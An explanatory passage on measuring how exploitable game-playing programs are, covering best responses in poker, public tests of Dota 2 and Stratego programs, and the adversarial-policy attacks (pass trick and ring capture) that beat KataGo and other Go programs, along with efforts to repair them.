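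In Go, a handicap in points would measure the gap more precisely than one in stones. One learner on the Go Magic course suggested giving Shin a bonus of 19 points, which an engine had estimated to be equal to his two stones. The game would start on an empty board, and the organisers could adjust the bonus one point at a time, whereas a third stone would add around 14 points at once.

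## Exploitability: how much the best-prepared opponent could win

Ratings and handicap matches measure how a program does against opponents who play in their usual way, not against someone who has studied it and wants only to beat it. In some forms of poker, researchers can calculate exactly how much such an opponent would win, but in chess and Go they can only look for such an opponent and see how well it does against the program.

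### Best responses

Suppose a program's strategy is fixed, so that it never adapts to its opponent. A best response is the strategy that scores most against it. The opponent may know everything about the program's strategy, including how often it bluffs, but can't see its hidden cards or predict its random choices. The program's exploitability is how much more than the value of the game a best response wins:

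$$e(\sigma)=\max_{\tau}\,u(\tau,\sigma)-v$$

Here *σ* is the program's strategy, *u(τ, σ)* is the average amount a strategy *τ* wins against it, and *v* is the value of the game for the opponent. If the players regularly swap seats, any seat advantage cancels out and *v* is zero. A perfect strategy has an exploitability of zero.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 per game. Always playing rock breaks even, and always playing scissors loses 0.1. No mixture of the three can do better than the best of them, so always playing paper is a best response and the player's exploitability is 0.1. Against opponents who choose at random, the same player breaks even, so a rating based on those games would show no weakness.

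Some researchers add up what best responses win from the two seats instead of averaging it. They call the total NashConv, and *StratFormer* (2026) halves it to get the exploitability. In two-player poker, one player starts each hand with a forced bet called the big blind, and the other puts in half as much. A player who folds every hand loses one big blind in the first seat and half of one in the second, so their NashConv is 1.5 big blinds and their exploitability is 0.75 big blinds per hand.

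### Being hard to beat and winning a lot

A strategy with low exploitability doesn't necessarily win much. A rock-paper-scissors player who picks each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, but only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. A player who always chooses paper would beat that opponent every time, but is as exploitable as possible because constant scissors would win every game. In a tournament full of people who favour rock, the player who always chooses paper would still finish first. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward this kind of brittle play.

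*AlphaExploitem* (2026) measures the opposite skill, taking advantage of weak opponents. It divides a player's winnings by what a best response would win from the same opponent. Against the player who chooses rock 40% of the time, always choosing paper gets 100% of the available winnings, and choosing at random gets none.

Perfect play wins more in poker than in rock-paper-scissors because many poker mistakes, such as folding a very strong hand, lose money even to an opponent who isn't trying to exploit them. A program designed only to be hard to beat can therefore still win a lot from people.

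Exploitability is an average, so a low figure doesn't mean that a program rarely loses. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. Obscuro is designed to play a strategy that nobody can beat on average, and such a strategy includes some risks. There is a small probability that it will fall into a line that loses in two moves, so any beginner who knows those moves will sometimes beat it.

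### Limit hold'em, where the calculation is possible

*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) presented an almost perfect strategy for the two-player version of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The program, Cepheus, learned by playing against itself. At each decision, it kept a running total of how much better each action would have done than its actual play, and favoured the actions with the highest totals. The computation took 68.5 days on 200 machines.

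Researchers find the exploitability of a poker program's strategy by working backwards from the end of the game. At each of the opponent's decisions, they use the program's known strategy to calculate how likely the program is to hold each possible hand, then choose the action that wins the opponent the most on average. Limit hold'em has about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> decision points, and until 2011 people thought the calculation was too large to carry out.

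Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, according to the extended version of the paper by Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017). To show how small this is, they imagined someone playing a best response without mistakes for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. This player would win about 60,000 big blinds on average, but the standard deviation from luck is about 39,000, so Cepheus would still have about a 6% chance of being ahead at the end.

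Bowling and colleagues also calculated the exploitability of older programs and played most of them against Cepheus for two million hands each. The table gives the losses in mbb per hand.

| Program | Loss to a best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
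| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

Matches against Cepheus, an almost perfect opponent, revealed only a small part of these weaknesses. Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus than the 2008 programs did, yet it was much more exploitable. Matches against strong humans didn't reveal the weaknesses either. Polaris narrowly beat professionals in 2008, although a best response would have won 235 mbb per hand from it. A professional typically hopes to win about 50 mbb per hand from a weaker player.

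Cepheus also did well against people without trying to exploit them. Bowling and colleagues put it online and looked at the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands. They ranked these players by their results in half of their hands and measured their losses in the other half, so that lucky players wouldn't look better than they were. Even the top fifth lost 87 mbb per hand, more than any of the older programs.

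### No-limit hold'em, where testers have to search

No-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any number of chips, has more than 10<sup>160</sup> decision points, too many for anyone to calculate an exact best response to a strong program. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a simple substitute, the local best response.

The local best response plays real hands against the program. After each of the program's actions, it uses the program's strategy to update the probability of each of the 1,326 hands that the program could hold. It then estimates the value of every bet it is considering, on the assumption that nobody bets again afterwards. For a bet of *a*, this value is

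$$U(a)=fP+(1-f)\big[w(P+a)-(1-w)(c+a)\big]$$

where *P* is the pot, *c* is the amount needed to stay in the hand, *f* is the probability that the program folds, and *w* is the probability of winning if it doesn't.

For example, suppose the pot is 10 big blinds, there is nothing to call, and the local best response has a 60% chance of winning. Checking is worth 6 big blinds. If the local best response bets 10, the program folds its weaker hands 40% of the time, and the local best response has a 50% chance of winning against the rest. The bet is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10), or 7 big blinds, so betting is better.

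Lisý and Bowling tested four entries from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the second- and third-placed programs of 2016. All four lost more than 3,180 mbb per hand, whereas they would have lost only 750 by folding every hand. The competition results did not reveal such large weaknesses, because the winning margin in every match among the top three programs of 2016 was less than 24 mbb per hand. Act1, the least exploitable program tested, had even lost its competition match against the more exploitable Slumbot.

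The weaknesses came mostly from shortcuts that made the game small enough to solve. The programs treated similar hands as identical and considered only a few bet sizes. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but had prepared for only two bet sizes. It lost 2,403 mbb per hand when the local best response used other sizes.

Any opponent that a tester finds gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a best response would win at least as much. The bound can be far below the true value. Against the program that distinguished every hand, the local best response lost 536 mbb per hand when limited to the bets that the program had prepared for, although a best response with the same limit would have won 90.

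The result also depends on how the tester sets up the search. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues trained a neural network to exploit a reconstructed version of Slumbot. The table compares the network's winnings with those of the local best response against the original Slumbot.

| Opponent | Bets allowed | Slumbot's loss (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Local best response | None (fold or call only) | 522 |
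| Local best response | 56 sizes, in all four rounds | 763 |
| Trained network | Size of the pot or all chips, in all four rounds | 1,259 |
| Local best response | 56 sizes, in the last two rounds only | 3,763 |
| Local best response | Size of the pot or all chips, in the last two rounds only | 4,020 |

The local best response won much more when it had to wait until the last two rounds to bet. Otherwise it bet before it had learned much about Slumbot's hand. Someone who had tried only the first two settings might have concluded that Slumbot was about as exploitable as a player who always folds.

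### Why the raw number says little in chess and Go

Exploitability is much less useful for comparing programs in chess and Go. Suppose a Go program always plays the same move in the same position and has the colour that should win with perfect play. If it makes a losing mistake in any position the opponent can reach, an opponent who memorised a winning sequence of moves would win every game. The program's exploitability with that colour is therefore the maximum possible if it makes even one such mistake, and zero otherwise.

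Stockfish and a beginner's first chess program might both get the worst possible exploitability score if each can be led into a losing mistake, although finding a winning sequence against the beginner's program would be far easier. Making some moves at random would stop a memorised sequence from working every time, but wouldn't necessarily fix any broader weakness.

In these games, it is more useful to measure how much effort, including computation and practice games, an attacker needs to find a winning strategy. This also depends on whether the attacker can run a copy of the program or only play against it. Timbers and colleagues show why this effort matters even in games where researchers can calculate exploitability. In Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker with six cards, they trained opponents against two strategies. One always folded and had an exploitability of 1. The other was a rough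 approximation of perfect play and had an exploitability of 1.01. Although these values are almost the same, the trained opponent had a harder time exploiting the second strategy.

A memorised win may fail as soon as the program varies one move. A strategy that wins from many openings, or against programs that search longer, reveals a more serious weakness. If it also beats programs that other people trained separately, the weakness probably comes from something they have in common, such as how they learn.

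### A trained opponent for AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues used a general method that also works for Go. If one player's strategy is fixed, beating that player becomes an ordinary learning problem. They trained a network much as AlphaZero was trained, but on the fixed player's turns, the search picked moves from that player's own policy network instead of assuming that player would play well.

They first checked the method in games small enough to calculate the exact answer. The trained opponent won between 95% and 99.9% of what a best response would have won against rough approximations of perfect play. Then they tried it on two Go programs they had trained with AlphaZero's method. Both programs used 800 steps of search per move but had learned to judge positions in slightly different ways. The first won only 23% of its games against the second, putting it about 207 Elo points behind.

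The trained opponent won roughly 20% of its games against the weaker program and 40% against the stronger one. Timbers and colleagues concluded that the weaker program was less exploitable. This is weak evidence, because either program would score 50% against a copy of itself if they alternated colours. A best response would do at least that well, so win rates of 20% and 40% don't show how much it would win. The difference may only mean that it was easier to make progress against the stronger program with this method.

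Making the training harder in stages worked much better. The opponent first learned to beat a version of the program that used one step of search per move. It then trained against versions that used 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800 steps, each time continuing from the network it already had. This produced win rates of around 90%. With alternating colours, a 90% win rate means that the program's exploitability is at least 40 percentage points out of a possible 50. Starting against a weak version probably helped because it gave the network some early wins, which it needs in order to learn what works.

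An ordinary opponent might not be able to find the same weaknesses. Each experiment used about 130 of Google's specialised processors, and the search had direct access to the program's policy network. Timbers and colleagues suggest that if outsiders can't study a program this closely, its developers may reasonably care more about its ordinary results. But keeping a program private doesn't fully protect it, since an attacker could train an imitation on its games and practise against that. The win rate alone also doesn't show whether the trained opponent had learned a few winning sequences or a general weakness.

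### Public tests and exploiter agents

Developers can also get a rough idea of a program's weaknesses by letting many people try to beat it. In April 2019, OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 at Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five each try to destroy the other's base. OpenAI then let the public play against it from 18 to 21 April. According to PCGamesInsider.biz's *Over 99 per cent of players couldn't beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot*, one purpose was to look for ways to exploit it.

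OpenAI Five won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. Without the 3,140 wins in games that people abandoned, according to Packt Hub, its win rate was 99.0%. But Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team was responsible for ten of the 42 losses, and that only three other teams won three games in a row.

ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that the team won its ten games in a row with the same strategy, split-pushing, in which players attack separate parts of the map so that the other team can't defend everywhere at once. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand tries, so the players had almost certainly found a weakness they could use repeatedly. For someone deciding whether to rely on the program against determined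 opponents, those ten games are more informative than the other 7,247.

An earlier OpenAI program, which played one-on-one Dota 2, had similar problems. It beat top professionals, one of whom called it unbeatable. OpenAI then set it up at a tournament, where people played more than 1,000 games against it and tried to win by any means. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes three types of trick that worked. In one, the player kept luring computer-controlled soldiers until dozens were following. Nothing like this had come up in the program's training.

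A longer public test gives people more time to find such tricks. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, entered their program in the public ranking of an online strategy game for two months. It finished first in all ten weekly standings and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The 189–67 score is useful evidence about exploitability, because one expert had 256 chances to look for weaknesses and still won only 26% of the games.

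Researchers can search for weaknesses automatically without training a new opponent. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, did this for TiZero, a program that plays a football video game. The search repeatedly changed details of the starting situation, such as the ball's position, and kept the situations in which another program would have done much better than TiZero. One weakness it found involved the offside rule. This kind of search shows where a program plays badly, but to exploit those weaknesses, an opponent would still have to bring about the same situations in a real game.

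DeepMind made the search for weaknesses part of training AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program. Alongside the main programs, it trained others called exploiters, some of which played only against the current main programs to find strategies that beat them. The main programs then played against the exploiters and learned to defend themselves. This should remove many weaknesses that ordinary self-play would miss, but it isn't an independent test of exploitability, because the main programs have practised against these exploiters. A new exploiter that starts from a different idea may still find a way to win.

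### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. There are more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible arrangements, far too many for the methods that solved limit hold'em. DeepMind's program DeepNash tried to learn an approximately perfect strategy through self-play. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes tests of DeepNash against other programs and against human experts on Gravon, a Stratego website. DeepNash won 42 of its 50 counted games there, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it ranked third on the site.

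*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that those games revealed little about DeepNash's weaknesses. Most of the best players had left the site by then. Those who remained didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a trick they could repeat. When DeepNash played openly at the 2023 world championship, it won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who played it won.

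Sokota and colleagues designed a harder test for their own program, Ataraxos. The program played Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships, 20 times over three weeks. The researchers told him that the program would not adapt to him, spread the games out so that he had time to prepare, and paid him $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. It then won 38 of 40 games against people at the 2025 world championship.

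In Barrage, a faster version with eight pieces per player, Niemeijer had even more practice. He first played 50 games against a version of Ataraxos without search, winning 21, losing 26 and drawing 3. He then played 50 against the version with search, which used the same strategy for arranging its pieces, winning 14, losing 31 and drawing 5. The added search may have outweighed anything he had learned, so the scores don't show whether the practice helped him.

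These results are good evidence that Ataraxos is better than any human player, including one who has time to study it. But Sokota and colleagues don't report its exploitability. Twenty games give a player little chance to find a hidden weakness, and the professionals who played Polaris missed a large one in that program. A better test would be to train a program over millions of games to beat Ataraxos. Other researchers should be able to afford this, since the code is public and the original training cost less than $8,000.

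## How weak opponents were trained to beat the strongest Go programs

Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent to beat a copy of AlphaZero, but that program was private, so outsiders couldn't study its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues used a similar method on KataGo, which anyone can download. They found two ways to beat it, one of them simple enough for people to learn.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) had already tried the idea on simulated robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned through self-play, and it lost to an ordinary blocker 47% of the time. The researchers then trained a new blocker only to beat this runner, using less than 3% as much training as the runner had received. The new blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, yet the runner lost 86% of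 the time. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time. The blocker had won because its position made the runner's network choose bad movements, not because it was physically in the way.

### Training against a fixed opponent

In the Go experiments, KataGo is the victim and the program trained to beat it is the adversary. KataGo's network stays fixed. Wang and colleagues assumed that an attacker can run the network on any position and see its output, but can't see its weights. Anyone with a copy of KataGo has at least that much access.

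The adversary trains by playing against KataGo instead of itself, and its network learns from these games much as KataGo's did from self-play. However, the network learns only from the adversary's own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns as well would teach it to imitate KataGo.

When the adversary looks ahead, it predicts KataGo's replies by sampling moves from KataGo's own policy, as Timbers and colleagues' program did. This lets it find traps that a search assuming good replies would reject, because KataGo could escape them with good play.

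This prediction is exact only if KataGo plays without search, since a search often changes which move KataGo chooses. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that repeats KataGo's whole search on each of KataGo's turns. It predicts KataGo much better, but against a victim that uses 4,096 visits, the adversary's search takes about 4,096 times as much computation. For training, they used the version that doesn't repeat the search.

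Like Timbers and colleagues, Wang and colleagues made the training harder in stages. They started the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo, which are public, and switched to a later version each time the adversary won more than half of its games. Once it could beat the strongest network playing without search, they increased KataGo's visits, mostly by doubling them, up to 131,072 per move. The adversary had to win 75% of its games before each increase. Like KataGo, it also learned to predict details such as who would own each point at the end, so it could learn even from games it lost.

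The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in KataGo's, and uses about 2% as much computation to evaluate a position. The adversary normally used 600 visits per move.

A program trained this way might simply become better at Go than KataGo, which would be useful but wouldn't reveal a particular weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for an adversary that beats KataGo, loses to players KataGo can beat, and takes much less compute to train than KataGo did.

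### Getting KataGo to pass too early

The first adversary was trained against KataGo without search, and it won 1,047 of 1,048 games. Its training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics card. That is 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary takes one corner and lets KataGo surround the rest of the board. It also puts a few stones inside KataGo's area that a human player would consider dead. Then it passes. KataGo passes too, which ends the game, and the computer counts the score.

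The computer removes stray stones only if the group around them could survive any number of enemy moves in a row. KataGo's group doesn't meet that condition yet, so the stray stones remain on the board. An empty area counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. The stray stones touch a large empty area, so KataGo gets no points for it.

For example, suppose the adversary is Black and its corner covers 80 points. Elsewhere there are 5 stray black stones, 70 white stones and 206 connected empty points. Black scores 85 and White scores 76.5, including a 6.5-point bonus, so Black wins by 8.5 points. Two human players would agree to remove those 5 stones, and White would win by more than 200 points.

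KataGo's evaluations did not predict its losses. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by about 134 points but lost by 86.

### The objection about scoring rules

Many Go players objected that this was a win on a technicality. In the online discussion *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, one player argued that KataGo was right to pass in a won position and that the attack worked only because KataGo had learned to play under different rules.

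KataGo had trained under these rules. Its self-play games used several sets of rules, and the network receives the rules of the current game as part of its input. Wang and colleagues used the most common set, which KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimated was used in between a few percent and 20% of the training games, depending on which small differences in the rules one ignores. They also left off the optional settings that make KataGo pass earlier to suit human opponents. The player withdrew the claim after someone pointed out that KataGo stops passing in these positions when it has more time to search.

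Another commenter in the same discussion accepted that KataGo's network had misjudged the positions but saw no need to fix the error. The commenter argued that the network only has to suggest moves for the search to check, and that training it to handle such an artificial trick might make it slightly worse at everything else.

The pass attack works only when KataGo searches very little. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits per move, and the attack no longer worked at 32 visits or more. An adversary that also simulated KataGo's search won 88% of its games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. Hardly anyone runs KataGo with so little search, so the attack is weak evidence about the program people normally use. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the fault lasted for years because nobody could use it to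 win under human rules.

The researchers answered the critics by blocking the trick and attacking again. They changed KataGo's code so that it couldn't pass until its only legal moves were inside completely safe territory. The old adversary then lost every game. The patched KataGo was nearly as strong as before, winning 461 of 1,000 games against the normal version when both used 2,048 visits.

The patch introduced a new fault. Sometimes neither player can move in part of the board without losing stones there, and the right choice is to pass. The patched KataGo had to play anyway. One adversary learned to win by setting up such positions, but it lost to the normal KataGo. The researchers therefore had to test any new attack on the normal version too.

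### Capturing a ring of stones

Training against the patched KataGo eventually produced an adversary that wins by capturing a cyclic group, a closed ring of connected stones. It removes the stones during normal play, so the result doesn't depend on how dead stones are counted at the end.

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which the adversary is White and KataGo is Black, with 1,600 visits per move:

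1. White plays poor moves from the start. Before move 10, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances is above 90%, and a strong human would also be well ahead.
2. At move 20, White begins to build a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards, this group is dead. White's other moves are mostly close to the edge, which leaves the centre to Black.
3. At move 74, White starts to use the dead stones as part of a trap. Over more than 100 moves, White surrounds the black stones in the top left, which now form a ring around White's small group.
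4. Until move 189, Black has simple moves that would save the ring and win by a huge margin. Black plays elsewhere.
5. White's move 189 makes the capture unavoidable. The game goes on for another 109 moves, but Black can't recover.

The team's Go expert thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a move to save the ring.

The adversary learned this plan gradually. After about 220 million steps of training, it was beating KataGo without search by attacking large groups that were short of liberties, most of which weren't rings. From about 270 million steps, it relied mostly on attacking rings. It could beat KataGo with 4,096 visits only after nearly 500 million steps.

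As the adversary improved against strong networks, it got worse against one of KataGo's earliest and weakest. That network makes many unnecessary defensive moves when it is ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group the adversary was attacking. Stronger KataGo networks play more efficiently, which left them more exposed to the attack.

The table gives the final adversary's results on the full-sized board. The adversary used 600 visits throughout.

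| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Normal | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Normal | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Normal | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Normal | 50 | 72% |

The adversary did at least as well against the normal KataGo as against the patched one, so the patch didn't cause the weakness. The last two win rates are much less certain than the others. With only 50 games, a result of 72% is consistent with a true win rate from about 58% to 84%.

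Whoever wins usually wins by a large margin. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, shows eight games against KataGo searching with ten million visits. The adversary won six of them by between 89.5 and 167.5 points, and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. It gives up most of the board to build the ring, so it has almost nothing left if the capture fails. The trap also needs space, and among smaller boards the adversary won only on those at least 12 by 12.

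Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 GPU, or about six years. That is about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, which is a lot for an attack. However, an earlier version that had used only 7.6% already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits, and an even earlier one, at 4.7%, won about 65%. Most of the computation later in training went to running KataGo's search. The adversary trained on about a million games, less than 2% as many as KataGo.

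### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

For most of a typical game, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances is above 99%. This estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates change more gradually and are less extreme, so a network of this general design can evaluate such positions better than KataGo does.

Some programmers already knew that rings caused trouble, but rings are rare in normal games, and nobody had found a way to produce them regularly. David Wu suggested an explanation to Wang and colleagues. Information about a group's liberties spreads from stone to stone through the layers of KataGo's network. In a ring, this information can travel all the way round to where it started, and the network may then count the same liberties again. A ring with five liberties might look as if it had ten or fifteen, which would make it seem perfectly safe.

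To see where the error arises, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. One position had a complete ring and the other had a gap in it, but the best moves and the likely winner were the same. They ran both through KataGo's network and compared the numbers that each layer produced. In layer 25, these were fairly similar. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. (A channel is a grid with one number for each point.)

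These channels seem related to rings. They changed in a similar way when KataGo's developers later trained it on ring positions, and they showed no unusual difference between two positions where the ring was already broken. But the study used only four pairs of positions, and the error may start before layer 26, because the later training began to have strong effects at around layer 21. The results fit Wu's explanation but don't confirm that the network counts liberties twice.

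Programmers had fixed several earlier faults in Go programs by hand. Programs often misjudged ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board, sometimes for dozens of moves. KataGo now uses separate code to work out ladders and gives the results to its network. Its developers also added to its training many examples of the flying dagger, the opening that Shin Jin-seo used in July 2026. They could fix these faults because they knew about them. But as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness the adversaries found, although players had used KataGo since 2019.

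### Can more search prevent the attack?

KataGo avoids the trap more often when it searches more. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo chose a winning move in five of those positions with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

Those games came from a less experienced adversary, which had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The final adversary sets traps that take longer to close, so KataGo has to search further ahead to detect them. In the adversary's wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 in the games where KataGo used fewer visits.

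KataGo can choose losing moves even with an enormous search. The researchers took five games that the adversary had won against KataGo with a million visits, returned to KataGo's last chance to avoid losing in each, and gave it a billion visits. It still chose a losing move every time. These positions are harder than average because they come from games KataGo lost, but a billion visits is about a hundred times more than programs typically use in tournaments against each other.

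Ten million visits would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. To finish the games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues ran 1,024 parts of the search at once, which makes the search less efficient. KataGo might therefore have done better than 28% if it had made the same number of visits one after another, but each move would then take too long for a normal game.

KataGo may win without recognising the trap. The researchers looked at ten games that the adversary lost, and in each one the adversary had built a ring or come within one stone of completing it. In four games the adversary missed a chance to capture, partly because its search predicted that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke through the ring or connected it to another group, usually with moves that a player might make anyway to finish off a won game.

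### Other Go programs

The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and it captured rings in those wins too. Wang and colleagues gave Leela Zero up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000. The adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies, so many of its predictions were wrong.

These win rates probably understate how vulnerable the two programs are, because a player who can adapt to the opponent does much better. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. Leela Zero searched about a tenth as much as it did against the adversary, which explains part of the difference. But a low win rate for an adversary trained to beat a different program is weak evidence that a program is safe.

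Other people have used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Fine Art and Sai. Different teams trained these programs, so the weakness doesn't come from anything unique to KataGo's training. Gleave and colleagues take this, together with the result of Timbers and colleagues, as strong evidence that AlphaZero's approach is inherently vulnerable. The evidence on rings supports a narrower conclusion, that Go programs of this kind tend to share one blind spot. It doesn't show whether the blind spot comes from self-play or from the design of their networks, which people later tried to change to fix it.

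### People who use the attack

Pelrine is one level below the top amateur rank, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. He learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then played without computer help. On the Go server KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available there at the time. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

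His method has three steps:

1. Build a small group and get the program to surround it, so that the program's stones form a ring.
2. Surround the ring from the outside.
3. Make the capture certain before the program starts to defend.

He also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. In one game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, he had set up the inner group by move 36 and surrounded the ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210. He also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, but Wang and colleagues don't report how many games he tried at that setting, so his success rate there is unknown.

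Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 a head start of three, five and nine stones, and won each time. A professional with nine extra stones would beat any opponent almost every time. By the estimates for Shin's match, nine stones are worth about 119 points, but capturing a large ring can make up that much at once. For each captured stone, the program loses a point and the attacker gains one, so capturing 60 stones changes the margin by 120 points. In the three games that *Adversarial policies in Go* shows, the adversary captured 51, 56 and 68 stones in total.

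In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's trap had many gaps at move 141. The program could easily have saved its group or captured some of the stones around it, but it did neither and resigned at move 227. The attack evidently doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves.

### Amateurs who beat the adversary

Tony Wang, the lead researcher and a novice at Go, won both of his games against the ring-building adversary, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He beat the adversary that uses the pass trick by 253.5 and 314.5 points.

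In these games, the adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict a human's moves, so its model of the opponent was poor. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much, because their attacks, which exploit particular flaws in a network, often failed even against different versions of KataGo.

Public games give better evidence of the adversary's level. The researchers put it on the Go server KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards. Other programs on the server lost to it in the same way as KataGo, while human novices beat it.

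### Ke Jie's comments

In an August 2026 livestream, Ke Jie, who lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017, said people can now beat the best programs by playing dumb, according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He said researchers had used a very weak program to beat strong ones, and people then found they could do the same by playing messy moves. In his account, the strong program goes along with these moves and is slowly worn down, even when it starts with nine extra stones. He called this a bug and said such wins don't come from real strength.

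Ke had once called AlphaGo perfect and said he wouldn't be confident of beating it even with three extra stones. He now said that he would certainly have won if he had known about the bug, and that he was shaken to learn that such a silly method could beat a program that had beaten him so easily.

His description is right about the nine stones but makes the method sound easier than it is. Wang and colleagues tested several simple scripts against KataGo, including random moves, moves around the edge, a spiral and copying KataGo's moves in mirror image. None of them worked well against the patched version, even when KataGo played without search. Bad moves aren't enough, because the attacker has to build a ring, surround it and keep enough territory to win. KataGo's developers have since made this harder by training it on such positions.

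Ke's claim about AlphaGo is plausible, since every similar program tested has shown the same weakness. But DeepMind retired AlphaGo in 2017, before anyone could try the attack on it. Even if AlphaGo had the same weakness, Ke couldn't have been certain of beating it. At Pelrine's success rate against Leela Zero, a player would win a best-of-three match about 74% of the time, though Ke is a much stronger player than Pelrine and might have done better.

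## Attempts to repair the Go programs

After the ring attack became public, KataGo's developer and the researchers who had found the attack both tried to remove the weakness by training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of repair in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Each repair stopped the original adversary or made new attacks harder to find, but the researchers could still train adversaries that beat every repaired program, usually by capturing another ring.

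Researchers who tried to repair the programs had expected Go to be a favourable case. Go programs already played far better than any human, unlike the image classifiers and language models of the time, and an attacker in Go can only make legal moves. Training an image classifier to resist attacks can make it less accurate on ordinary images, but Go has no such conflict in principle, because perfect play would withstand any opponent. The ring attack was also a clear first target, because anyone who understands it can easily teach a novice to defend against it.

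### Three definitions of robustness

Tseng and colleagues define robustness in three ways. A program is human-robust if it doesn't lose through mistakes that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. The test uses a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game and can hand some of the program's decisions to such a person. The program fails if the person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a much better result. The observer picks the moments because a person couldn't know in advance when the program was about to blunder. The better result must be intentional because people can escape a trap by luck. Beginners, for instance, often waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, and sometimes break up a trap by accident.

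Training-compute robustness is the amount of computation an attacker needs to train a successful adversary. For a program *π*, it is

$$C_p(\pi)=\min_{\alpha}\{\text{compute to train }\alpha\;:\;\Pr(\alpha\text{ beats }\pi)\geq 1-p\}$$

where the adversary *α* may use no more computation per move than *π*. If *p* is 0.5, the attacker has to win half the games. The cost is then never more than that of training *π* itself, since an attacker could repeat that training and break even. Nobody can try every possible way of training an adversary, so a successful attack only gives an upper limit on the cost, and a failed one proves nothing.

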